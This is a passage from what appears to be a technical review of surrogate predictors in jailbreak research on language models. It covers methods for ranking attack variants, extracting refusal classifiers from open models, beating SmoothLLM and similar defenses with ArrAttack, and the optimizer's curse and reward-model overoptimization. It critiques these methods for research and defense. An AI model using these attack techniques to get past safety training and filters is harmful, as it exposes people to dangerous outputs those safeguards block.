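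The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the proxy. Comparing every pair among 100 variants takes 4,950 comparisons per request. For GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench, the savings would disappear if each comparison cost more than about 1% of a query to the target. But Zhang and colleagues trained on only 60 of the 80 requests, and counting only the 90,000 replies to those 60 lowers the break-even point to about 1,800 requests.

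The weakest assumption in Zhang and colleagues' count is that an attacker without a surrogate tries each variant up to 20 times before moving on to the next. If half the variants of a request always failed and the other half succeeded 85% of the time, the average success rate would be 42.5%. An attacker who chose variants at random and tried each up to 20 times would need about 21 queries on average, almost all of them on variants that never work. Switching to a new variant after every failure would cut the average to 2.4, without a surrogate. A perfect surrogate would then save only 1.2 more queries, and the attacker would need about 100,000 requests to break even. Real requests vary more than this, but much of the reported saving could come from no longer retrying variants that fail.

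### A classifier inside the target

An attacker who has a copy of the target can look inside it for a predictor of refusals. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) proposed that safety training creates a classifier inside a language model, and that this classifier determines whether the model refuses a request. They tried to extract an approximation of the classifier from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5.

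A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates at each of a series of layers. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured how clearly these numbers separated harmful requests from harmless ones at each layer. The separation peaked partway through the layers and then declined, which suggested that the classifier does not need the whole model.

They then cut the model off after a chosen layer and took the list of numbers h for the last token of the request. From these they fitted a simple predictor of whether the full model would refuse:

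C(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + c))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant c, leaving the model's own layers unchanged. Another classifier produced the labels by sorting the full model's replies into refusals and answers.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured agreement with the full model using the F1 score, TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP is the number of refusals the predictor identifies, FP the number of answers it mistakes for refusals and FN the number of refusals it misses. The predictors for all four models scored above 80% with only the first 20% of the layers.

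Half the test requests were harmless, and the models answered most of these while refusing more than 90% of the harmful ones. According to the published counts, simply labeling each request as harmful or harmless would have matched the models' refusals with an F1 score of 93% to 97% on one dataset and 83% to 95% on the other. A high score on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence that the extracted classifier has captured what is distinctive about a particular model.

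Attacks are a better test because they make the model answer plainly harmful requests. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues ran GCG, the token-swapping attack, on the full models and checked whether the successful inputs also fooled the extracted classifiers. In most settings more than 70% did, but only when the classifier used at least half of the model's layers.

They also built inputs to fool a classifier made from half of Llama 2, then tried those inputs on the full model. The full model complied with 70% of harmful requests, compared with 22% when they ran GCG on it directly. Attacking the classifier took 350 seconds per input instead of 850 and used less than half the memory.

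Attacking the classifier can work better than attacking the model directly because the attack has an easier goal. GCG normally pushes the model toward one fixed opening sentence, while an attack on the classifier only has to make it predict compliance, whatever the wording. The experiment therefore changed the goal as well as the model, and the new goal may explain much of the improvement. Two of the other models, Granite and Qwen 2.5, also left little room for improvement because direct attacks already succeeded on 91% and 94% of the requests in the same dataset. All these figures count replies that did not refuse, whether or not they contained anything harmful.

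The case for an embedded classifier also rests on the assumption that a model's first token reveals whether it will refuse. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in about 10% of cases where a model refused a plain request but complied with a jailbroken version, both replies began with the same word. This weakens the theoretical argument more than the experimental results, because Noirot Ferrand and colleagues labeled whole replies.

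Access to the model's internals greatly reduces the data needed. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues used about 1,000 requests per dataset with one reply each, while Zhang and colleagues collected 120,000 replies per target. But when a commercial model's weights are secret, only its developer can extract a classifier from it. The extracted classifier also covers only the model's own refusals, whereas a surrogate trained on a system's replies can learn the combined effect of the model and any filters around it.

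### New kinds of attack

All of Zhang and colleagues' variants came from one attack technique, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to other techniques. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested transfer between techniques in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the internal activations of five open models whether an attack would succeed.

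When the training data included every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and trained new probes, leaving out one method each time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes did consistently better. More complex probes also did poorly on unfamiliar methods.

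One likely reason is that a probe can score well by recognizing the attack method. On the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. The method is therefore a strong clue to whether an input will succeed, but this clue doesn't help with methods the probe has never seen. The results weaken the case for using probes in a search but don't rule it out, because a search needs only a good ranking. A probe can rank candidates well and still have low accuracy if its threshold between success and failure is wrong.

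Two related 2026 papers leave open the question of transfer between attack methods. In *TempQ-Jail*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a text-to-video model behind an input filter. They trained a surrogate on 450 past attempts and then froze it. For each of 70 new requests, the surrogate ranked 40 candidates from a fixed set of generators, and the attack sent up to ten of them. The surrogate separately predicted whether a candidate would pass the filter and whether the video would show sustained harmful content. It multiplied its predictions for the video by the chance of passing, so candidates the filter would probably block got low scores.

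Fang and colleagues succeeded on 65.4% of requests within ten queries, compared with 61.4% for the best rival method. The difference is about three requests, and some of it may come from the wider mix of candidates. The average number of queries fell from 6.8 to 6.3. Saving half a query per request would offset the 450 training examples after about 900 requests, if the rival method required no setup of its own.

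Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, trained a predictor for the narrower task of estimating gradients. Some attacks on open models compute a gradient, which shows how to change the input to make a chosen output more likely. The predictor estimates it from the model's internal state, which is much faster than computing it. On Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8% but allowed about 12 times as many attempts per second, giving roughly six times as many successes in the same time. The attack changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model, so it cannot be typed into a chatbot. The researchers tested the predictor on new requests from the same source as its training data, and say each new use requires retraining.

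## Can one predictor tell which attacks will survive unfamiliar defenses?

A predictor that worked on unfamiliar targets and defenses would be much more useful than one tied to a single target, because collecting new training data for every target takes a lot of work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) present such a predictor in *One Model Transfer to All*, as part of an attack called ArrAttack. They write that their "robustness judgment model" can evaluate jailbreaks "for any target model with a wide variety of defenses".

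The predictor takes the text of a prompt and returns a score between 0 and 1. It receives no information about the target or its defenses, so each prompt gets the same score for all of them. These scores can rank prompts well everywhere only if the order of prompts by probability of success is about the same for every combination of target and defense. Li and colleagues think this condition holds. They suggest that a prompt that beats one defense activates neurons with strong connections to harmful content, and that those neurons will also be difficult for other defenses to suppress. They support this with attack success rates but do not examine the neurons.

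### The defense behind the labels

The training labels come from a defense that Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in *SmoothLLM* (2023). They noticed that changing a small share of the characters in a string produced by GCG usually makes the attack fail. SmoothLLM therefore makes N copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy and collects the model's responses. An automatic check marks each response as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM returns a jailbroken response if more than half are jailbroken, and otherwise returns one that is not.

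Let α be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. For an even number of copies, the probability that the vote stops the attack is

P(stopped) = Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from N/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of N. The vote exaggerates differences between prompts. With ten copies, a prompt whose altered copies succeed 30% of the time gets through about 5% of the time, while one whose copies succeed 70% of the time gets through about 85% of the time.

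SmoothLLM, which adds random typos to prompts, cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from about 50% to below 1% on Llama 2. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request in ordinary sentences. Random typos ruin a string of meaningless tokens but leave an ordinary sentence readable, and SmoothLLM has to keep such sentences readable so that the model can answer ordinary users. Even so, in one setting the typos lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

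*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) applies a similar analysis to all defenses that vote over altered copies of a prompt. Whether an attack survives these defenses depends on how often its altered copies still work. This gives a mathematical reason to expect a predictor to transfer to some extent among them, at least between defenses that alter prompts in similar ways. No such argument covers defenses that add protective text to the prompt or change how the model chooses its words.

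### From altered copies to labels

Li and colleagues started with 150 harmful requests and an undefended copy of Llama-2-7B. An automated search repeatedly reworded each request. It favored rewordings that drew a harmful response, as scored by a small classifier called GPTFuzz, and that stayed close to the original request, as scored by an embedding model. The search produced 49,125 successful prompts.

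Li and colleagues then altered each prompt 20 times, as SmoothLLM would, and counted how many copies still succeeded. This step took 982,500 trials, about eight times the number of replies Zhang and colleagues collected per target. Under SmoothLLM's rule, a prompt with 11 or more successes beats the defense. Li and colleagues dropped prompts with 9 to 13 successes, which left 42,730. They labeled prompts with 14 or more successes 1 (robust) and those with 8 or fewer 0, then fine-tuned another copy of Llama-2-7B to predict the label from the prompt.

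Dropping prompts with middling success rates removes many labels that depend on luck. Suppose a prompt's altered copies each have a 50% chance of succeeding. Without the filter, the prompt would be labeled "robust" 41% of the time and "not robust" 59%. The filter removes it from the data 69% of the time. But a search will also turn up borderline prompts, and the predictor was trained on few of them.

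The judge's mistakes also become errors in the labels. Robey and colleagues found that models often respond to a heavily altered prompt by saying that the question consists of unrelated words, and that several judges count this reply as a jailbreak. If GPTFuzz makes the same mistake, some prompts were labeled "robust" because their altered copies were unreadable.

The 42,730 prompts also cover only 150 requests, with an average of 285 rewordings each. A model trained on them can learn a lot about how wording matters for those requests, but less about requests on other subjects.

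### What the predictor added

Li and colleagues tested the predictor by adding it to the rewording search as another criterion for choosing prompts. They used three open models from 2023 and four defenses: SmoothLLM; DPP and RPO, which add protective text to each prompt; and a defense that paraphrases the prompt before it reaches the target. The table shows the average percentage of test requests on which the attack succeeded, as judged by GPTFuzz.

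| Setting | Model and defense pairs | Search without the predictor | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM on Llama 2, the source of the labels | 1 | 15.8 | 25.5 |
| SmoothLLM on Vicuna and Guanaco | 2 | 28.3 | 61.5 |
| The other three defenses on Llama 2 | 3 | 37.9 | 54.1 |
| The other three defenses on Vicuna and Guanaco | 6 | 31.6 | 52.0 |
| All pairs | 12 | 31.3 | 51.9 |

The predictor raised the success rate in all 12 pairs. It added about 20 percentage points even where both the model and the defense were new to it. This is evidence of transfer, at least by GPTFuzz's standard. On undefended models, the predictor lowered the success rate slightly, by 1 to 6 points.

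The success rate on Vicuna with DPP rose from 2.6% to 6.1%, so even after the improvement the defense held for 94% of requests. Some of the gain may have come from longer searches, since each prompt had to meet one more criterion. Li and colleagues could have measured this effect by adding a filter that rejected the same share of prompts at random.

In four of the six pairs where both the model and the defense were new, the defense used protective text optimized for a different model. For example, the RPO text used on Vicuna and Guanaco was optimized for Starling-7B. This mismatch may have made the defenses easier to beat. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that a borrowed defense works better when it comes from a model that behaves like the new one. The advantage over borrowing from a random model was about 4 percentage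 points by a keyword judge and 1.5 points by a language-model judge.

All the prompts in this test were rewordings from the same kind of search. Across different kinds of attack, surviving SmoothLLM is a poor guide to surviving other defenses. Li and colleagues also ran two older attacks on Vicuna: AutoDAN-HGA, which evolves prompts from a handwritten template, and ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it inside another task. Against SmoothLLM, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded on 47% of requests and ReNeLLM on 14%. Against SafeDecoding, a defense that changes how the model picks its next word, AutoDAN-HGA succeeded on 18% and ReNeLLM on 41%. A predictor that had perfectly learned which prompts survive SmoothLLM would therefore have favored AutoDAN-HGA, even though it was the less successful attack against SafeDecoding.

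### Test requests in the training data

Li and colleagues selected 780 harmful requests and used 150 to train the predictor, 579 to train a prompt generator and 196 for the final tests. These subsets add up to 925, so some requests must appear in more than one. Li and colleagues state that the generator's subset does not overlap with the other two, but they do not say the same of the predictor's subset and the test subset.

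Both of those subsets must therefore fit into the 780 − 579 = 201 requests that the generator did not use. Together they contain 150 + 196 = 346, so the number they share is at least

346 − 201 = 145

If the published sizes are right, at least 145 of the 150 requests used to train the predictor are also in the test set, and they make up at least 74% of it.

The overlap probably helped the predictor in the rewording search, where it scored new versions of requests it had already been trained on. Zhang and colleagues' proxy had the same advantage on known requests.

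Another comparison by Li and colleagues largely avoids this problem. On test requests, the full ArrAttack replaces the rewording search with a generator, a language model trained to turn a harmful request directly into a jailbreak. Li and colleagues trained one version of the generator on the search's successful prompts and another on prompts that the predictor had also helped to select. Over the same 12 pairs, the first version averaged 42.9% and the second 58.6%. The predictor scored prompts for the 579 requests it had not trained on, and the test used requests that the generator had not seen. The gain of nearly 16 points suggests that the predictor learned something that applies to new requests.

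The predictor's accuracy is harder to judge. Li and colleagues do not report its accuracy on prompts held out from training, or its calibration, which is how well its scores match actual success rates. Their results allow only a rough check. With the predictor, the search succeeded on 88.8% of requests to undefended Llama 2, but on only 25.5% when SmoothLLM protected the model. If the search accepted only prompts that the predictor labeled robust, fewer than 30% of them survived the defense used to train the predictor. Prompts correctly labeled robust should survive about 85% of the time or more, so the predictor would be badly overconfident, although it could still be useful for ranking prompts. The gap would be weaker evidence of overconfidence if the search used the score as one factor among several and sometimes accepted prompts with low scores.

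### A second judge

GPTFuzz helps select the prompts that train the predictor and the generator, and it also grades the finished attack. The paper's headline results come from those grades. If GPTFuzz tends to misclassify certain responses as jailbreaks, each stage can favor prompts that produce those responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends against using the same judge to guide a search and to grade its final results.

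Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the responses in the main comparison. It read each response along with the original request and rated the response from 1 to 10. Only a 10 counted as a success. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, averaged over three models and six defenses. AmpleGCG generates attack strings like those of GCG.

| Attack | Judged by GPTFuzz | Judged by GPT-4 |
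|---|---|---|
| ArrAttack | 57.7 | 42.8 |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 34.0 | 29.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| AmpleGCG | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Requests sent unchanged | 5.7 | 5.2 |

ArrAttack ranks first under both judges, but its lead over the best rival shrinks from about 24 points with GPTFuzz as the judge to 10 with GPT-4. GPT-4 gave it a lower success rate in all 18 combinations of model and defense. On Vicuna, its average under GPT-4 was 41.7%, almost the same as ReNeLLM's 41.4%. The largest relative drop, from 33.7% to 10.2%, was with SmoothLLM on Llama 2, the combination that supplied the predictor's labels.

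Neither figure is the true success rate. Requiring a perfect score probably excludes some harmful responses. ArrAttack also stops as soon as it records a success, so if GPT-4 graded only the response that GPTFuzz had counted as a success, it did not grade what further attempts would have produced. On the other hand, GPT-4 makes mistakes too, and ReNeLLM may have benefited from using a related model, GPT-3.5, to write and check its prompts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends measuring a judge's precision and recall on responses that people have labeled, which would help determine how far to trust each column.

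The low success rate of unchanged requests is also an unfair baseline, because it seems to come from one response per request, while ArrAttack gets up to 50 attempts per request on Vicuna and Guanaco and up to 200 on Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to an undefended Llama-2-7B 100 times each, and half of the requests succeeded at least once, as graded by a language model with strict instructions. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Part of ArrAttack's success on Llama 2 could therefore come from repetition. This matters less for the test of the predictor, because ArrAttack made many attempts both with and without it.

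### Robust or merely harmless?

A prompt can survive a defense by hiding a harmful request well enough that the safeguards miss it, or by no longer making a harmful request. If rewording turns a request for help stealing a car into a question about why certain cars get stolen, the target will answer it behind almost any defense, including one that adds typos to the prompt. *SEMA* (2026), a study of attacks that span several messages, calls this "intent drift" and notes that an attacker could replace a question about making a bomb with one about baking a cake and pass any test that looks only for refusals.

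Li and colleagues' labels may not separate harmful answers from harmless ones. They describe GPTFuzz as sorting responses into "jailbreak" and "reject", which leaves no obvious place for a harmless answer. It also appears to receive the response without the original request, in which case it could not check whether the response answers the request. The main protection against the prompt drifting from the original request is an embedding model that compares the two. The finished attack must have a similarity of at least 70%, but two questions about car theft can have similar embeddings even if only one is a request for help with a crime.

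A predictor trained on such labels could increase the share of harmless prompts. Suppose one prompt in five has drifted into a harmless question that the judge still counts as a success. If 90% of these and 30% of the real jailbreaks survive the typos, harmless questions make up 43% of the survivors. A predictor that learned to pick out survivors would then more than double the share of harmless questions and raise the measured success rate.

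Li and colleagues' instruction to the predictor also fits this explanation. It defines a robust sentence as one whose original meaning is still clear after random changes, which is true of almost any plainly worded question. The labels depend on actual responses, so training on them should have given the model a narrower definition, but a plain question with a harmless answer could meet the labeling criteria too.

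Adding the predictor to the search also moved prompts further from the original requests. On undefended models, average similarity fell by 0.3 percentage points on Llama 2, 2.6 on Vicuna and 4.8 on Guanaco. Gains in success rate against the four defenses increased in the same order, from 14.5 points on Llama 2 to 19.0 on Vicuna and 28.1 on Guanaco. This pattern would appear if drift caused the gains, but also if a longer search caused them and happened to move prompts further from the requests. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

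Li and colleagues print three successful attacks on Llama 2, and the predictor gave all three prompts a score of 0.99. Two of the printed responses are mostly general information that a reader could find in an encyclopedia, and one of these adds that the police have ways to trace the criminals it describes. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes counting a response as a success only if it is relevant to the original harmful purpose, factually correct, in a workable order where order matters, and complete enough to use. These two responses would probably fail that test. Three examples are too few to show how common the problem is, though researchers usually print examples they consider convincing.

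Drift is unlikely to explain all of ArrAttack's success. Even when GPT-4 compared each response with the original request, it gave the top score on 42.8% of requests. But Li and colleagues published only GPTFuzz's ratings for the tests that isolate the predictor's contribution. The predictor may have found better-disguised requests, milder ones or both. People could grade the responses from those tests against the original requests to find out which.

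The same doubt applies to the attack's transfer to commercial models. Li and colleagues took 50 prompts that had worked on Llama 2 and sent them to other models. The prompts succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4 and 40% on Claude 3, compared with 74% and 8% for the best rival attack. The Claude 3 result is impressive if the responses were harmful, but a mild question also transfers well because every model will answer it.

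### Defenses since 2024

No one seems to have replicated ArrAttack independently or tested its predictor on defenses from 2025 or 2026. Its success on newer systems is therefore unknown, though there are reasons to expect it to be lower.

None of the six defenses was a content filter, though deployed systems usually have one. Xin, Chen and colleagues point this out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* and criticize earlier evaluations for testing models without filters. An output filter reads the response, so disguising the request does not help if the answer is recognizably dangerous. A prompt could therefore be robust to typos, paraphrasing and protective text and still fail every time against a filter. A harmless question would pass, which gives drift an even greater advantage.

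Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a review with new experiments, that current models have much stronger built-in safety training than the models on which researchers developed many attacks. They tested nine attacks on two newer open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that a defense's effectiveness depended heavily on the model and the attack. A single score for all targets and defenses cannot represent these differences. It may still be good enough to choose among rewordings of one request, which is all ArrAttack uses it for.

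Mia and colleagues found that a defense can block an AI agent's unsafe final response while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remains compromised. The predictor learned only from final responses, so it could give a low score to a prompt that makes an agent take a harmful action without producing a harmful answer.

Researchers can now test the claim more widely with *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), an open testing framework that includes 19 attack methods, 29 defenses and 14 target models. They could freeze the predictor, have it score a fixed set of prompts and measure the rank correlation between those scores and the real success rates for each target and defense. If the correlation were high for all of them, it would be fair to call the predictor universal. If it were high only for defenses that alter the prompt's wording, the predictor would still be useful, but an attacker would first need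 to know what kind of defense the target had.

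## Why does a search find the surrogate's mistakes?

Even a predictor that ranked attacks well against every target would tend to overestimate the attack it ranked first. A search picks the candidate with the highest prediction, and that prediction is more likely than the others to contain a large error in the candidate's favor. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option turns out worse than its estimate, even if none of the individual estimates is biased.

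### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers other cases. Let x̂ be the champion, the candidate that the surrogate ranks first, and let x* be the candidate that is truly best. Then

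g(x̂) − f(x̂) ≥ g(x*) − f(x*)

because the champion has the higher prediction and x* has the higher true value. If the surrogate is unbiased, the right side averages zero, so the champion's over-prediction averages zero or more. The proof does not require the errors to be normal or independent.

Calculating the size of the over-prediction takes more assumptions. Suppose the true success probabilities in a pool follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation t, and the surrogate adds an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), and the champion's prediction averages

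μ + √(s² + t²) × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. It is about 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Part of the champion's lead over the average candidate is real and part is luck. Under these assumptions, the real share is t²/(s² + t²), the fraction of the predictions' variance that comes from true differences between candidates. The champion's true value therefore averages

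μ + t²/√(s² + t²) × m(N)

and the difference between the two formulas is the expected over-prediction:

s²/√(s² + t²) × m(N)

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive equivalent formulas.

The table applies these formulas to a pool whose average candidate succeeds 20% of the time, with s and t both equal to 0.10.

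| Candidates in the pool | Champion's predicted success | Champion's true success | True success of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| 100 | 55% | 38% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 43% | 52% |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the champion's predicted success by about 10 percentage points and its true success by about 5. The surrogate is still very useful, since a random candidate would succeed only 20% of the time. When the errors are equally large for all candidates and unrelated to their true values, the curse inflates the champion's predicted success, but the champion is still the best choice for someone who knows only the predictions.

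Errors that candidates share do not affect which one wins. If a surrogate overrates every variant of a request by 10 points, the order stays the same, so s should measure only the errors that differ between candidates. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high. If the errors are identical, the chance falls to 50%, and the winner's estimate is right on average. A pool full of near-copies therefore produces less over-prediction than you would expect from its size.

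Real differences between candidates also weaken the optimizer's curse, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. Their *Correction* (2007) raised this to 0.54, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

The normal model gives impossible values near 0% and 100%. In the table's example, it gives about 2% of candidates a negative probability of success. For a pool of 100 million, roughly the number of combinations Timm and colleagues counted, it puts the champion's average prediction slightly above 100%. The model is especially unsuitable for a well-defended target, where most candidates almost never work.

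Arbuzov avoids the problem by adding the errors to the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), which can take any value. Suppose a typical candidate succeeds 1% of the time, and the true log-odds and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the highest predicted success rate out of 100 would typically have a predicted rate of about 26% and a true rate of about 6%. With 1,000 candidates, these figures would be about 50% and 9%. The surrogate would still have found a candidate that succeeds about nine times as often as a typical one, but anyone who relied on its prediction would expect a success rate more than five times too high.

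### Accurate surrogates with bad champions

The usual measures of a surrogate's accuracy average its errors over the whole pool. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) proves three theorems about how little such averages reveal about the champion.

Their first theorem concerns R², a standard measure of how well predictions match true values:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

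where f̄ is the average true value. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Ma and Zhao prove that R² can be as close to 1 as one likes while the champion is the worst candidate in the pool. For example, suppose that half of 1,000 candidates work 90% of the time and the other half never work. A surrogate predicts every rate perfectly, except that it gives one of the useless candidates a 100% chance of success. Its R² is 0.995, and the search sends the useless candidate.

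The theorem also covers the opposite case. If two candidates work 1% and 2% of the time and the surrogate predicts 50% and 90%, R² is about −20,000, but the surrogate picks the better candidate.

The second theorem is that two surrogates can have the same mean squared error even if one picks the best candidate and the other picks the worst. Suppose one of 100 candidates works half the time and the other 99 never work. Surrogate A overrates each useless candidate by 6 percentage points and underrates the working one by 6, so it still ranks the working one first. Surrogate B makes a single error, predicting a 60% success rate for one useless candidate, so it ranks that candidate first. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0036.

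These two theorems show what can happen but don't establish how often it does. They also explain why a surrogate's training matters. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) argues that minimizing squared error is the wrong goal when the purpose is to find the best candidate, and that learning to rank is closer to the right one. Zhang and colleagues' proxy follows that approach by comparing pairs of variants.

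The third theorem describes how over-prediction can grow with the size of the pool. Suppose the errors average zero, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The champion's expected over-prediction is then at most

2σ√(ln N)

however the errors are correlated. Ma and Zhao also show that it can really grow at this rate. If all the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the expected over-prediction is at least

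(1 − 1/e) × σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For large N this also grows in proportion to √(ln N).

With σ = 0.10 and N = 100, the two bounds are about 15 and 43 percentage points, and the exact figure for equally good candidates is 25 points. Growth with N is slow, and going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises √(ln N) by only 41%. For small pools, the exact values of m(N) are a better guide than the logarithm. Hu and Tang note that the common approximation √(2 ln N) gives 1.67 for four candidates, while the true value is 1.03.

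### Extrapolation

The calculations so far treat errors as random noise of the same size for every candidate. But a surrogate usually makes larger errors on candidates unlike its training data, and a search tends to pick those candidates.

Suppose a pool has 90 familiar candidates and 10 unfamiliar ones. True success rates in both groups average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points for familiar candidates and 30 points for unfamiliar ones. On average, the highest-ranked familiar candidate has a predicted success rate of 48% and a true rate of 42%, while the highest-ranked unfamiliar one has a predicted rate of 69% and a true rate of 25%. The search will therefore usually send the unfamiliar candidate, although the familiar one is much more likely to work.

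A surrogate can also be wrong in a consistent direction outside its training data. Suppose that in the training data, the success rate rises steadily from 5% for very short inputs to 25% for inputs of 200 words. A surrogate that fits a straight line to these data predicts 85% for an input of 800 words. The data contain nothing to contradict this prediction, even if such long inputs never work. A search that can generate inputs of any length will keep making them longer.

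More data of the same kind would reduce the random errors but would not correct this one. An ordinary accuracy test would miss it because the test inputs come from the same range as the training inputs. Engineers have the same problem when they use surrogates to choose designs. *HFORD* (2026), a study of inductive components for computer chips, describes an "optimization illusion" in which a surrogate is accurate on held-out designs and predicts that the chosen design will meet its target, but a full simulation shows that the design misses it by a wide margin. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) notes that an optimizer favors designs that are rare or absent in the training data because the surrogate's errors there make them score better.

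### Over-optimized reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from chatbot training. Developers train a reward model as a surrogate for human judgment. It predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when the chatbot is adjusted too far.

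Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on 90% of these labels. They then generated n responses to each prompt, picked the one that the proxy ranked highest and scored it with the gold model. As n grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score followed the formula

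R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual responses, and α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Since d grows slowly with n, the gain also declines slowly. If it peaked at 100 responses, it would take about 5 million to eliminate it. Searching a fixed pool is therefore a fairly weak form of optimization. Training the chatbot on the proxy's scores moved it much further from its original responses, because each step started from the result of the last one. An attack search that keeps editing its best candidates could move away from the surrogate's training data in the same way.

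Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. They reason that independent, normally distributed errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but could never make it fall. Rare, very large errors could also explain the fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the frequency of extreme errors determines whether further optimization becomes useless or harmful. A predicted probability can be wrong by at most 100 percentage points, but an error of 50 points is extreme if nearly every candidate has a true success rate around 1%.

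Later experiments in other settings show the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained to satisfy a list of grading criteria. Its independent score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell while the score used for training rose to 72%.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the peak depends on the amount of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, although ln M fitted almost as well. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million would raise it by only 41%.

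In their theoretical model, the gain also cannot exceed about √(2 × min(K, ln M)) standard deviations, where K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d. Screening far more candidates than there are training comparisons would therefore add little to the gain. This limit assumes that the quality of one response cannot be predicted from the quality of another, so a surrogate that learns general patterns might do better.

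### When random choice does better

A surrogate does worse than random choice only if it overrates weak candidates more than strong ones. If its errors are unrelated to the candidates' true values, a stronger candidate is more likely to get the top score than a weaker one, so the top-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as a random one.

In the normal model, let r be the correlation between a candidate's true value and the surrogate's error. The champion's true value then averages

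μ + (t² + rst)/√(s² + t² + 2rst) × m(N)

which is below the pool's average when r is less than −t/s. This can happen only if the errors vary more than the true values. With μ = 0.20, t = 0.10, s = 0.20 and r = −0.8, the champion of 100 candidates has an average prediction of 54% and a true success rate of 9%, compared with 20% for a random choice. With 1,000 candidates, its true success rate falls below 6%.

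A change in the target could produce such a correlation. A surrogate trained on an unfiltered model might give its highest scores to inputs that draw the most openly harmful answers. If the developer then adds an output filter, the filter is most likely to block those answers. Poor training data can have a similar effect. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a surrogate trained only on below-average candidates did worse than random choice for most of the search.

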